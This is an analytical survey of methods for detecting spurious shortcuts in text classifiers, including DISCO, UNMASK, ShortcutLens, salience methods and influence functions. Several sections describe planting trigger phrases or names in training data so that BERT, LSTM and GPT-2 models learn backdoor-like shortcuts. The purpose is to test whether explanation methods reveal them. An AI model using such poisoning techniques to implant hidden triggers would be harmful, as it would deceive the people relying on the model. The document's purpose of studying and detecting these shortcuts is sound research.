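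The sepsis rules revealed an obvious shortcut. The first one predicted sepsis when the phrase "sepsis major surgical" was important to the network, and it matched 209 training notes without exception. About 70% of the septic patients' discharge notes mention sepsis by name, but only 17% of their other notes do. A classifier that looks for the word would presumably do worse on those other notes. Sushil and colleagues trained a new classifier for them and did not report how the old one performed on them, so the paper does not test this prediction.

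Another problem with rules about single words is that each rule has low coverage, because most words occur in few texts. Imitating the model closely can therefore take hundreds of rules, as Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021) describe in *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*. They grouped related words into broader features and found that rules about the groups imitated the model better. DISCO instead looks only for phrases that push the model toward one label, without trying to account for every prediction.

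### How DISCO selects its rules

Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024) designed DISCO for classifiers with two labels. It needs the training texts and the model's predictions, but no access to the model's internals. It has three steps.

DISCO begins by listing every word sequence that occurs often enough in the training texts. For SST-2, a sequence had to be 2 to 10 tokens (words or pieces of words) long and occur in at least 100 texts. For Movies, a set of longer film reviews, it had to be 4 to 10 tokens long and occur in at least 20 texts. DISCO can't find shortcuts that occur in fewer texts than these minimums.

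The next step keeps sequences that go together with one of the model's predictions. DISCO measures this by normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For a pattern s and a predicted label y,

NPMI(s; y) = log( P(y|s) / P(y) ) / ( −log P(s, y) ).

P(y|s) is the share of texts containing s for which the model predicts y, P(y) is the share of all texts for which it predicts y, and P(s, y) is the share of all texts that contain s and for which it predicts y. NPMI is −1 if s and y never occur together, 0 if they are independent, and 1 if neither occurs without the other.

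Suppose a phrase occurs in 2% of the texts, the model predicts "positive" for half of all texts, and it predicts "positive" for 95% of those containing the phrase. Then P(s, y) = 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019, and

NPMI = log(0.95 / 0.5) / (−log 0.019) = 0.642 / 3.963 ≈ 0.16.

The score is this low despite the consistent association because most positive predictions occur without the phrase. Even if the model predicted "positive" every time the phrase occurred, the score could not exceed 0.18. If the phrase occurred in 20% of the texts and nothing else changed, NPMI would be 0.39. NPMI therefore favors common patterns, unlike ordinary pointwise mutual information. Zhang and colleagues do not give the cutoff they used.

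DISCO calculates these shares from predictions, while the z-test in *Competency Problems* uses true labels. The difference is probably small in practice, because a fine-tuned model usually labels most of its training texts correctly. A high NPMI could therefore mean only that the phrase often occurs in positive reviews, and the model may recognize those reviews by other words.

The last step, which Zhang and colleagues call the causality check, is meant to separate these cases. DISCO looks for neutral contexts, which are pieces of training text for which the model is undecided. If P(y₀|c) is the probability the model gives one of the two labels for context c, the context counts as neutral when

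|2P(y₀|c) − 1| < ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. DISCO then inserts the pattern into many such contexts and averages the model's predictions. If the average for the rule's label exceeds 0.7, it keeps the rule.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an invented dataset in which all book reviews are positive and all film reviews are negative. A model trained on it might classify "this book is badly written" as positive. DISCO would detect that "this book" is associated with positive predictions, then combine the phrase with contexts such as "is on the table". If the model still mostly predicted "positive", DISCO would make "this book → positive" a rule.

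### What the causality check leaves open

In a neutral context, even a pattern with a weak effect can change the prediction. The effect can be measured in log-odds, the logarithm of a label's probability divided by that of the other label. If DISCO's threshold is read as a predicted probability, a pattern has to move an evenly balanced context from 0.5 to 0.7, which raises the log-odds by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Suppose the same pattern, associated with "positive", occurs in a review whose other words lead the model to give "negative" a probability of 90%. If the effects on the log-odds simply add up, the probability of "positive" rises from 10% to 21%, and the model still predicts "negative". Changing the prediction would take an increase of more than 2.2. Real networks don't simply add up evidence, but the example shows why a rule can pass the check and still have an override rate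 near zero on texts with clear evidence for the other label.

The check also keeps reasonable rules. Zhang and colleagues give "the best movie → positive" as an example of a rule, and a sentiment classifier should treat that phrase as praise. They leave it to people to decide which rules are wrong.

The inserted text can also make a sentence ungrammatical. For the rule "because he's → negative", one test text began "while because he's laughing at the movie". Such errors may affect a model's output unpredictably, so some of the change could come from the insertion itself. Inserting randomly chosen phrases would show how often a pattern passes for this reason, but Zhang and colleagues do not report this comparison.

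They tested DISCO on four datasets: the two sets of film reviews, MultiRC, and CLIMATE-FEVER. In MultiRC, the model judges whether an answer to a question about a passage is true. In CLIMATE-FEVER, it judges whether a document is relevant to a claim about the climate. In these two datasets, a pattern consists of one sequence from the question or claim and one from the passage or document. The table shows how many candidates remained after each step.

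| Dataset | Frequent sequences | After NPMI | After causality check | Share passing the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 350 | 228 | 154 | 68% |
| SST-2 | 125 | 67 | 17 | 25% |
| MultiRC | 547 | 130 | 127 | 98% |
| CLIMATE-FEVER | 272 | 79 | 77 | 97% |

The check removed three quarters of the candidates on SST-2 but only 5 of 209 on MultiRC and CLIMATE-FEVER combined. Either nearly all the candidates on those two datasets influenced the model, or the check was too easy to pass. Pattern length may partly explain the difference. Patterns averaged 2.2 tokens on SST-2 and 7.3 on MultiRC, and a longer insertion makes up more of the text the model reads.

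### Agreement with other explanations

Zhang and colleagues had no record of what drove the models' predictions, so they compared the rules with two methods that explain single predictions. LIME scores each word's importance by removing words from a text at random and fitting a simple linear model to the changes in the prediction. ExPred is a model trained on passages that people marked as reasons for the label. If a rule is faithful, its words should be among those that these methods rank highest.

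The agreement score is a version of normalized discounted cumulative gain, a measure from web search that rewards putting the right items first. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three words, a, b and c, whose importance scores are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. For a rule with the pattern "a b", the score is

0.5/log₂2 / ( 0.5/log₂2 + 0.1/log₂3 ) = 0.5 / 0.563 ≈ 0.89.

The pattern scores 0.89 even though it includes the least important of the three words, so a score around 0.9 is less impressive than it may seem.

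The comparison covered the 15 rules with the highest coverage for BERT. It left out CLIMATE-FEVER, which lacks the marked passages that ExPred needs.

| Dataset | LIME, NPMI only | LIME, with causality check | ExPred, NPMI only | ExPred, with causality check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 0.923 | 0.913 | 0.680 | 0.695 |
| SST-2 | 0.836 | 0.839 | 0.779 | 0.824 |
| MultiRC | 0.885 | 0.902 | 0.798 | 0.814 |

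Adding the causality check raised agreement in five of the six comparisons, but the average gain across all six was only 0.014. The largest gain, 0.045, was on SST-2 with ExPred. DISCO achieved most of the agreement when it selected patterns by NPMI alone, so this test gives little evidence that the check separates causes from associations. Scores for random phrases would have shown how much agreement arises by chance. Even perfect agreement would show only that the phrases mattered on the texts examined, not that they led to wrong predictions on other texts.

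### Planted phrases

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues planted known shortcuts by putting artificial phrases at the start of training texts and tying each phrase to a label. In film reviews, for example, "the following comment is" went with negative reviews and "ike hurricane october precipitation" with positive ones. Each dataset had eight such phrases. Either 20% or 80% of the texts contained a planted phrase (the contamination rate), and either 60% or 90% of those texts had the label tied to it (the bias, which corresponds to the label rate). They counted a phrase as found if DISCO's output included the rule linking it to its label.

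| Dataset | 20% contaminated, 60% bias | 80% contaminated, 60% bias | 20% contaminated, 90% bias | 80% contaminated, 90% bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 0% | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| SST-2 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 62% |
| MultiRC | 12% | 12% | 88% | 100% |
| CLIMATE-FEVER | 38% | 38% | 62% | 100% |

DISCO found most of the phrases when the bias was 90% but few when it was 60%. Finding few at 60% may not be a fault, because a phrase that appears with a label only 60% of the time is a poor guide to that label. The models may not have learned to rely on such a phrase, and a method that describes the model should then leave it out. A separate test of whether each model relied on each phrase is needed to distinguish a shortcut that DISCO missed from an association that the model didn't use.

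The planted phrases were also far more common than real shortcuts such as the overlap pattern in MNLI. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), planted actor names had a significant effect even when only 0.1% of the training reviews contained them. We can't tell from DISCO's results at 20% and 80% whether it would find a shortcut that rare.

The abstract of *DISCO* says that the method found all the planted shortcuts on MultiRC, "resulting in an 18.8% regression in model performance". It found all of them only in the setting with the highest contamination and bias. The results section says that planting the phrases had "minimal effect on test performance", and the paper does not reconcile the two statements. Figure 4 plots performance for the four contaminated settings but not for a model trained on clean data, so readers cannot use it to calculate a drop.

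Neither statement would show that the shortcuts caused errors on new text. The researchers left the test texts clean, so the planted phrases never occurred there. The rules therefore had zero coverage in the accuracy formula above and could not decide any prediction. A drop in performance would mean that the model had learned the actual task less well. Performance should stay stable even if the model followed the phrases whenever they appeared. Measuring the damage requires putting a planted phrase into test texts that have the other label. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* did this with the actor names, and accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54%.

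### Developers' ratings

Zhang and colleagues then asked whether the rules help people recognize bad reasoning. They extracted rules from BERT, an LSTM, and SBERT, a variant of BERT designed for comparing sentences, all trained on the original datasets without planted phrases. Four machine learning developers independently judged whether each rule was a "wrong reason", meaning it was impossible to understand or implausible for the task.

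The researchers measured how far the four agreed by Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where P is the average share of pairs of raters who agree on a rule and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The developers agreed completely on MultiRC, and kappa was at least 0.54 for BERT and SBERT on CLIMATE-FEVER. For the LSTM on SST-2 it was −0.041, slightly worse than chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to very short rules such as "n't → negative". A developer could reasonably call that rule wrong, because "isn't bad" is mild praise, or right, because negations may be more common in complaints.

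The full agreement on MultiRC is of limited use because some of the rules there are easy to reject. Many contain the question mark and separator symbol that stand between a question and its answer. Every question in the paper's examples has them, so this half of the pattern doesn't narrow down which texts the rule applies to. The other half can be a phrase such as "of the world trade center", which has no general connection with whether an answer is true.

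Raters can also agree with each other and still be wrong about where the model fails. The experiment did not check whether models made more errors on texts matching the rejected rules than on texts matching the accepted ones. It had no comparison group of developers who saw only example texts or explanations of single predictions, so it does not show that rules work better than either.

### The claim about out-of-distribution risk

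According to the abstract, DISCO "helps assess the model's risk when encountering out-of-distribution (OOD) data". Zhang and colleagues argue that incorrect shortcuts such as "in its → positive" could do more harm on OOD data than on familiar data. They cite the causality check, where the model followed the pattern in new contexts.

These texts can't support the claim by themselves because they have no true labels. DISCO assembled them from a pattern and an unrelated context, and many are too garbled for anyone to label. The model's predictions on them show that the pattern has some influence, but not that it leads to errors. The paper reports no accuracy on labeled OOD data. It describes DISCO's rules as easier to interpret than h-discrepancy, a score that earlier work used to estimate the effect of a domain change, but it does not compare how well the two predict errors.

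The researchers already had what they needed for a small test of the claim. Movies and SST-2 both contain film reviews, and some of the rules conflict. BERT trained on Movies had the rule "this film → negative", while SBERT trained on SST-2 had "this film → positive". (The first rule is puzzling because the phrase is shorter than the four-token minimum the paper gives for Movies.) If BERT relied on its rule, it should misclassify positive SST-2 sentences more often when they contain "this film". The researchers could have checked this by running the trained model on SST-2, whose sentences already have labels.

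For now, DISCO can suggest which phrases to look for in a new domain, but not how many errors to expect from them.

Zhang and colleagues list several limits of their method. The neutral contexts all come from the training data, which restricts their variety, and selecting for neutrality may make them unlike ordinary training text. DISCO does not separate legitimate reasons from spurious ones. The theory allows patterns with gaps, but the experiments used only unbroken sequences. The lexical overlap rule does not depend on particular words, so DISCO in its current form can't find it.

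### Inspecting rules by hand with ShortcutLens

DISCO leaves the final judgment to people, who need to see more than a list of phrases. *ShortcutLens* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents an interactive tool that shows each pattern together with the texts that contain it. The tool needs a labeled dataset but no trained model. A pattern consists of one or two words, or their parts of speech, with a fixed distance between them if there are two. For each pattern, the tool displays the number of matching texts and the label rate, which Jin and colleagues call productivity. If the user adds a model's predictions, the tool also compares the model's accuracy on the matching texts with its accuracy on the whole set.

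One of the two experts who helped develop ShortcutLens used it on SpaCE2021, a Chinese dataset for spatial reasoning. The dataset's creators had taken sentences from fiction and essays, swapped words such as "inside" and "outside", and had annotators judge whether the result made sense. The creators found the average test accuracy of nine models, 69.2%, suspiciously high compared with the 54.2% from always answering "false". The expert looked for patterns with at least 100 matching texts and a label rate of at least 75%, and found five. Accuracy on the test texts that matched these patterns was 8.1 points higher than on the whole test set.

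Reading the matching texts revealed a difference between two patterns that the label rate alone would not have shown. Of the 143 texts with a noun followed by "left", 87% were labeled "false". In the test set, this pattern matched 15 texts, all labeled "false", and the models' predictions on them were 96.3% correct. The expert decided to use "left" less often in the next version. The other pattern, a numeral before "in", matched test texts that all came from the same original sentence. This association came from how the creators built the dataset, and it would probably matter little on text from elsewhere, where that sentence would not recur.

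A pattern with a high label rate can also be too rare to matter. The second expert examined CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences, and found a punctuation pattern associated with the ungrammatical ones. It mostly matched variants of one sentence containing "this girl", and only two of the matches were in the evaluation set. The expert judged the pattern safe to ignore.

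Eight other experts tried the tool and found it useful, but one of their conclusions shows how easily people can misread such statistics. The expert saw that the models' accuracy on texts matching a pattern was higher than the pattern's label rate, and concluded that the models exploited the pattern. But a model that always followed the pattern would get every counter-example wrong, so its accuracy would equal the label rate. If both figures referred to the same texts, the models must have classified some counter-examples correctly, which is evidence against complete reliance on the pattern. Higher accuracy on matching texts can also mean that those texts are easy. Accuracy on the counter-examples alone would help distinguish these explanations, but the tool's summary combines the counter-examples with the other matching texts.

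The interviews measured whether experts liked ShortcutLens and found plausible problems using it, but not whether they could predict a model's errors. The tool handles only single sentences, so it could not examine NLI pairs, and its overview becomes unusable beyond about 300 patterns.

### Rules proposed by language models

Newer methods use a language model to propose the patterns. In UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava used to study MNLI, the model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, writing each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. Code can express patterns that DISCO can't, such as a high overlap between two sentences or a hypothesis above a certain length.

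UNMASK then tests each pattern for an association with a label in one part of the data and repeats the test in another part, which removes many chance findings. Next, it keeps the rule if the classifier predicts the rule's label more often on the counter-examples than on texts without the pattern. Finally, GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and another language model checks the result. UNMASK confirms the rule if the probability of its label falls significantly and by more than a small minimum (3 points for the NLI models).

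Of ten rules found in MNLI, UNMASK confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Three rules about contradiction affected BERT but not RoBERTa, although both models learned from the same data.

On the sentiment dataset SST-2, DISCO kept 17 rules, while UNMASK tested five patterns on BERT and confirmed none. UNMASK also confirmed none of the eight patterns it tested on IMDB, another set of film reviews. The two methods examined different patterns, and their tests also differ. DISCO adds a phrase to an undecided text, so any phrase that expresses praise is likely to pass. UNMASK removes a phrase from a real text while preserving the sentiment. If a rewrite replaces "delightful" with "charming", a good classifier should still predict "positive", so the rule fails the test. UNMASK's test is therefore better at excluding legitimate reasons for a prediction, which would cause false alarms if the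 rules were used as warnings.

Ravuru and Srivastava also used the confirmed rules to retrain the classifiers to rely less on the patterns. The most successful retraining method raised accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0% for BERT and by 4.1 points for RoBERTa. This links the rules to an OOD failure more directly than any of DISCO's experiments do, because reducing reliance on the patterns also reduced the errors. For BERT, the same method left accuracy on SNLI almost unchanged, at about 80%. The rules described real weaknesses, but a developer could not have told from them how much those weaknesses mattered on a particular new dataset. The researchers did not use the rules to forecast accuracy on either dataset.

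The choice of patterns mattered in a task on toxic online comments, where a classifier can learn to treat the mention of a group, such as a religion, as a sign of toxicity. The ten single words with the strongest statistical association were all insults, while UNMASK's ten patterns included words for six of the eight groups that the dataset's annotators had marked. Retraining BERT with UNMASK's patterns raised its accuracy on the worst combination of group and label from 59.0% to 71.8%, while retraining with the single words raised it to 64.8%. The test comments came from the same dataset, so these gains show that the patterns identified groups on which the classifier did badly, but not how it would do on another website.

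UNMASK can't find shortcuts based on topic or style if nobody can write them as a short test. Removing a pattern can also change other properties of the text. When several patterns occur together, the system removes them all, so the measured effect may be larger than that of any one pattern. In a manual check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept their correct label.

An earlier system, *DISCERN*, starts from a classifier's known errors and uses two interacting language models to describe what the misclassified texts have in common. It needs labeled examples of failure, so it can explain errors on a new domain only after someone has found them.

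*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) looks for patterns inside the classifier. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down the classifier's internal activity into features, most of which are inactive for any given text. In a classifier for news topics, one feature responds to sports statistics. The paper's tool, SAEfarer, shows example texts for each feature and a table of the correct and incorrect predictions on texts that activate it. Because a feature can cover many different wordings, it may capture a shortcut that a phrase rule would miss. In an unlabeled domain, a developer could still see which texts activate the feature, but would need labels to make the table of predictions.

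Another option is to use the rules as the classifier. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026), language models write these rules using string operations and regular expressions (a notation for text patterns). Fidelity is perfect by design because there is no separate network that the rules might describe incorrectly. A developer can work out exactly which rules will decide the label of a new text, but still has to find out whether those rules give the right answer in the new domain.

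## Planted shortcuts as a test of other explanations

DISCO and UNMASK describe how a classifier behaves across a whole dataset. Most explanation tools cover one prediction at a time, either highlighting the words that mattered most or retrieving the training examples that influenced it most. A developer who reads enough of these explanations may notice that the classifier relies on an actor's name or a punctuation mark. To measure how often this works, researchers need a model whose shortcuts they already know, which is rare with natural training data. So they plant a shortcut, as Zhang and colleagues did with their artificial phrases, and measure the explanation's recall, which is the share of cases where it reveals the shortcut.

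### How salience methods score words

Salience methods score the importance of each word in a text, and they can disagree sharply. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows four explanations of the same BERT prediction about a film review. The name "eastwood" scores highest of all the words in one explanation, lowest in two and in the middle in the fourth. A developer who suspected that the model relied on names could not tell from these explanations whether it did.

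Three of the four methods use the gradient, which measures how much the model's output changes when a word's embedding (the vector, or list of numbers, that represents the word inside the network) changes slightly. The simplest method scores a word by the length of its gradient vector. "Gradient times input" multiplies the gradient by the embedding, number by number, and adds up the products. The gradient can be close to zero when the model is already certain, so integrated gradients averages it along a path from an uninformative baseline, such as all zeros, to the real text. The fourth method, LIME, removes words at random.

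Without a planted shortcut, researchers often test such scores by deletion. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) blanked out the sentences of a prompt in order of importance and measured how fast the probability of the model's answer fell, using Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. On two datasets, its new method beat the existing ones in all 40 comparisons. But according to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the altered inputs are out-of-distribution unless the model has trained on similar ones, so the drop may partly reflect how unfamiliar they are to the model. Gradients describe the effects of tiny changes, so they may not predict what happens when a whole word is removed. A planted shortcut avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs because the model has seen texts containing it during training.

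### Planted tokens in BERT and an LSTM

Bastings and colleagues planted three types of shortcut, using artificial tokens that did not occur in the original data:

- Single token: one token goes with label 0 and another with label 1.
- Token in context: the same tokens indicate the label only if a third token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and the label depends on which comes first.

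They took SST-2, the longer IMDB film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labeled for toxicity, and added copies of texts from each dataset to enlarge it by 20%. They inserted a shortcut at random positions in each copy and gave the copy the label that the shortcut indicated, regardless of what the text said. For the two multi-token types of shortcut, they also inserted single tokens from the shortcut into some of the original texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone would not be enough to predict the label.

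They then checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. On test texts that all contained one, BERT and the LSTM were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. Since the planted label was independent of the original one, the models must have followed the tokens even when the rest of the text pointed the other way. The override rate was therefore close to 100%, and a faithful explanation (one that matches what actually drives the prediction) should rank the planted tokens first. If the shortcut has k tokens and D is the set of test texts, the score is

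precision = (1/|D|) Σ |top k tokens ∩ planted tokens| / k.

This is also the recall, because the number of tokens inspected equals the number planted. The table gives the results for SST-2. Integrated gradients uses the all-zeros baseline here, and LIME uses 3,000 altered copies of each text.

| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
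|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The best method for BERT was the worst for the LSTM on the two-token shortcuts. A precision of 0.5 on these shortcuts can mean that the method always finds one token of the pair and misses the other. Success on single-token shortcuts also did not carry over to harder cases. In the LSTM trained on IMDB, gradient times input found all of the single-token shortcuts but only 35% of the tokens in context.

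Minor settings mattered about as much as the choice of method. Averaging the gradient's components instead of taking its length cut BERT's score for single tokens from 0.99 to about 0.4, probably because positive and negative components cancel. On IMDB, replacing the all-zeros baseline with BERT's mask token raised the single-token score of integrated gradients from 0.59 to 0.99. LIME found 67% of the single tokens in the toxicity data with 100 altered copies per text and 98% with 1,000. These numbers come from one training run per model, so small differences mean little. A developer can repeat the test on another kind of model before choosing a method, but still has to guess what type of shortcut the real data contain.

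### Weaker shortcuts in language models

A token that perfectly determines the label is an easy test case. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* used rarer and less consistent shortcuts, actor names in film reviews, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 language model. When 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name, swapping in the name tied to the wrong label lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. At 1%, the model misclassified every such review. At 0.1%, with names that appeared with their associated label only 80% of the time, accuracy still fell by 4 points.

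The researchers traced the effect to a few attention heads, components that move information from one word to another. These heads responded to the name and pushed the model toward a label before it had processed the whole review. Switching them off reduced the average loss from 30 points to 6. The paper's own salience method, Head-based Token Attribution, follows the output of such heads back to the words they used.

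The researchers made two copies of each of 1,000 positive reviews, inserting the planted name into one and a random name into the other. They then measured how well the importance each method gave the inserted name separated the two copies. The new method and LIME both did better than integrated gradients. The new method left a wider gap between planted and random names, which helps when the right threshold for flagging a word is unknown, and it ran the model once per text instead of 3,000 times. The random names also check for false alarms, but only among names, which the researchers already knew to inspect.

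*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) planted irrelevant features, such as the presence of a date, in 10% or 90% of the examples used to train newer language models further. It then measured how robust the models were on out-of-distribution data, but did not test whether an explanation would have revealed the planted feature.

### Influence functions

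A word can be important because of a shortcut or because it legitimately expresses the label, and a highlight looks the same in both cases. The training examples behind a prediction may show where the model picked up the habit. The direct way to measure an example's effect is to delete it, retrain the model and compare the predictions, but this takes one training run per example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics that estimates the result from a single trained model. In the version that Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, applied to text, the influence of training example i on a prediction is

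influence(i) = ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(i).

L(i) is the model's loss on training example i, which is high when the correct label gets a low probability. L(test) is the loss on the new text, calculated as if the model's own prediction were correct. ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. If the two gradients point in similar directions, adjusting the parameters to fit example i better also makes the model more confident in its prediction on the new text. H⁻¹ accounts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains the parameters in different directions. Removing an example with a positive score should lower the model's confidence in the new prediction, and removing one with a negative score should raise it.

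The theory holds only for convex models, whose loss has a single lowest point, and BERT is not one. Han and colleagues therefore retrained BERT without the 10% of training examples that had the highest scores for a given prediction. Confidence in that prediction fell by an average of 11.6 points in NLI and 6.0 in sentiment analysis. Removing a random 10% changed it by 0.1 and −1.7 points. The scores do identify examples that affect the prediction. But Basu, You and Feizi (2019) point out in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that the approximation can be inaccurate for groups of examples, because removing a group changes the network's parameters more. A shortcut usually comes from a group, so its total effect is harder to estimate than the effect of one example.

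### Lexical overlap in influential examples

Highlighting words does little to reveal the lexical overlap rule, since every word of the hypothesis is part of the pattern. Han and colleagues looked for the pattern in influential training pairs instead. They trained BERT on 10,000 MNLI pairs and explained its predictions on 30 pairs from HANS, one per template. For a pair about a manager and a secretary, one of the strongest supporting training examples was "Inverse price caps" with the hypothesis "Inward caps on price". That example is on an unrelated topic, but its two sentences share most of their words.

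To quantify this, they plotted each training pair's influence against its word overlap and fitted a quadratic curve. A large positive coefficient means that the most influential pairs, in either direction, tend to have high overlap. The average coefficient was 0.0033 for HANS pairs and 0.00065 for 50 ordinary MNLI pairs. This suggests that overlap matters less in ordinary text than in a test built around it.

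The coefficient was almost identical for HANS pairs that BERT labeled as entailment (0.00328) and for those it labeled as non-entailment (0.00330), where it had not followed the overlap rule. The influential examples therefore indicated that overlap was relevant to a pair, but not whether it would decide the prediction, which is needed to predict errors. Han and colleagues call the pattern a necessary but not sufficient sign that the model exploited the shortcut. They were also testing a natural shortcut that they already suspected, so their experiment does not measure recall the way an experiment with a planted shortcut does.

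### Combining words and examples

Reading long training texts in search of a common feature is tedious. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, proposed highlighting the words that make each influential training example influential. They first tried this on IMDB, where some reviewers state a rating such as "8/10". In 100 test reviews that contained a rating, replacing it with an extreme rating of the opposite sentiment changed 38% of BERT's predictions, so the model used the ratings.

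The researchers then checked whether the top five words in each explanation included a number from 1 to 10. Such a number appeared for 78% of the reviews with integrated gradients alone, 99% with the best combined method, and only 48% with another combination. On HANS, they counted how often the top word in the influential training pair occurred in both of the pair's sentences. The rate was 81% for the best combination and 17% for randomly chosen words.

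They also tested nine graduate students in language processing and machine learning, who examined film-review classifiers trained with planted adjectives, first names or pronouns. For each classifier, the students saw explanations of ten misclassified reviews and could test the model on their own texts. They identified 3.7% of the planted words with influential training examples alone, 31.6% with highlighted words in the test reviews, and 47.0% with the combined method. So they missed more than half at best, even though they knew that the shortcut consisted of particular words and saw only reviews the model had misclassified.

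Pezeshkpour and colleagues consider the need for a good validation set the biggest limitation. The explanations highlighted ratings because every test review contained a rating. If the available texts lack the pattern that will later cause errors, the explanations may never highlight it.

### When unusual training examples mislead

Some training examples influence many predictions without explaining any of them well. *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) examined this problem in a classifier for pictures of dogs and fish. The examples that appeared most often in explanations were class outliers, ambiguous pictures on which the model had a high loss. A variant called relative influence penalizes examples that affect many predictions, in order to suppress these outliers. It returned more relevant and more varied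 pictures.

The experiment planted three rules in a set of text messages labeled as spam or legitimate. One rule labeled all French messages as spam, another labeled messages under 30 characters with a question mark as spam, and the third labeled messages with four digits in a row as legitimate. The classifier learned the rules reasonably well, with 83% to 92% accuracy on the test messages they covered. A good explanation of its prediction for such a message should retrieve training messages covered by the same rule, including exceptions with the other label. The share of these messages among the ten retrieved was 82% for influence functions, 79% for datamodels (a method that trains many models on different subsets of the data and compares them), and only 30% for relative influence.

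Nematov and colleagues explain that messages covered by a rule, and especially the exceptions, have a high loss because their labels look wrong. Relative influence suppresses outliers, so it hid the evidence for the rule. Pezeshkpour's students had used the same variant when they found only 3.7% of the planted words, although Pezeshkpour and colleagues attributed that result to students giving up on long examples. The outlier problem appeared mainly in the images. On the text rules, ordinary influence functions did well, and relative influence, which was meant to fix the outlier problem, caused the poor results.

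### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In all of these experiments, researchers knew which shortcut to look for and chose inputs that contained it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that this makes explanations look more useful than they are. Their experiments used only images (X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs). They planted a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in the images of one class. They counted a model as relying on the signal if adding it to images of other classes switched more than 85% of predictions to the class with the planted signal, and as normal if it switched fewer than 10%.

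The gradient methods highlighted the tag when the model relied on it and the image contained it, but none of the methods reliably revealed the blur. The methods also produced false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues compared each heat map with an ideal one that marks only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For integrated gradients on the dog photographs, similarity was 0.79 when the model relied on the tag and 0.77 when it ignored the tag. A developer would have concluded from either map that the model relied on the tag, which was false in the second case.

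They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. When nobody had mentioned that a classifier might rely on a planted signal, the median rating for classifiers that did was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three types of explanation. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Among people who had been warned, the median fell to 2 only with a method that directly tests a named concept, such as "tag".

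Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the problem may lie in what people can see in the explanations. For each of three planted signals, they trained 100 image classifiers with the signal and 100 without. They then trained another network to identify from an explanation which group a classifier belonged to, and tested it on explanations from classifiers it had not seen. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With heat maps, the network was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of simple shapes and at least 98.7% of the time on another. It often succeeded even on images without the signal, where people could see nothing suspicious. The researchers also criticized the earlier paper's similarity scores because heat maps of pure noise could score above 0.96.

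The reply shows that explanations can contain evidence of an unknown shortcut, but it doesn't give developers a way to use that evidence. The detecting network had learned from dozens of classifiers with the same planted signal, so the signal was unknown to the person but not to the network. A developer who has only one classifier and doesn't suspect a shortcut lacks those examples.

The objection may apply less to text, because people can read a highlighted word, whereas a blurred background is hard to mark on a heat map. But they may still not understand how the classifier uses the word. In the user study of *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), people saw words that a classifier used to detect fake reviews. Without further explanation, they either ignored the words or made up reasons that did not match the model's behavior.

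UNMASK answers the objection more directly because a language model proposes patterns that no person has named. Ravuru and Srivastava chose BERT and RoBERTa partly because earlier work had established which shortcuts each model uses, so they had something close to a known answer. UNMASK found the overlap and negation patterns again, but these are among the best-known shortcuts, and descriptions of them may well have been in the language model's training data. Ravuru and Srivastava did not run the stricter test of planting a pattern that appears in no publication.

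### From finding a shortcut to predicting errors

High recall on planted shortcuts is weak evidence that a method's warnings on natural data would be correct. Suppose a classifier uses 1,000 words, ten of which are real shortcuts, and a method detects 90% of the shortcuts but also flags 5% of the harmless words. Only nine of its roughly 59 warnings would be correct. Planting shortcuts measures the 90% detection rate. Tests with random names or clean models estimate the 5% false-positive rate, but only for the artificial signal. In natural text, many words are important for good reasons, and nobody has a complete list of the ones that are shortcuts.

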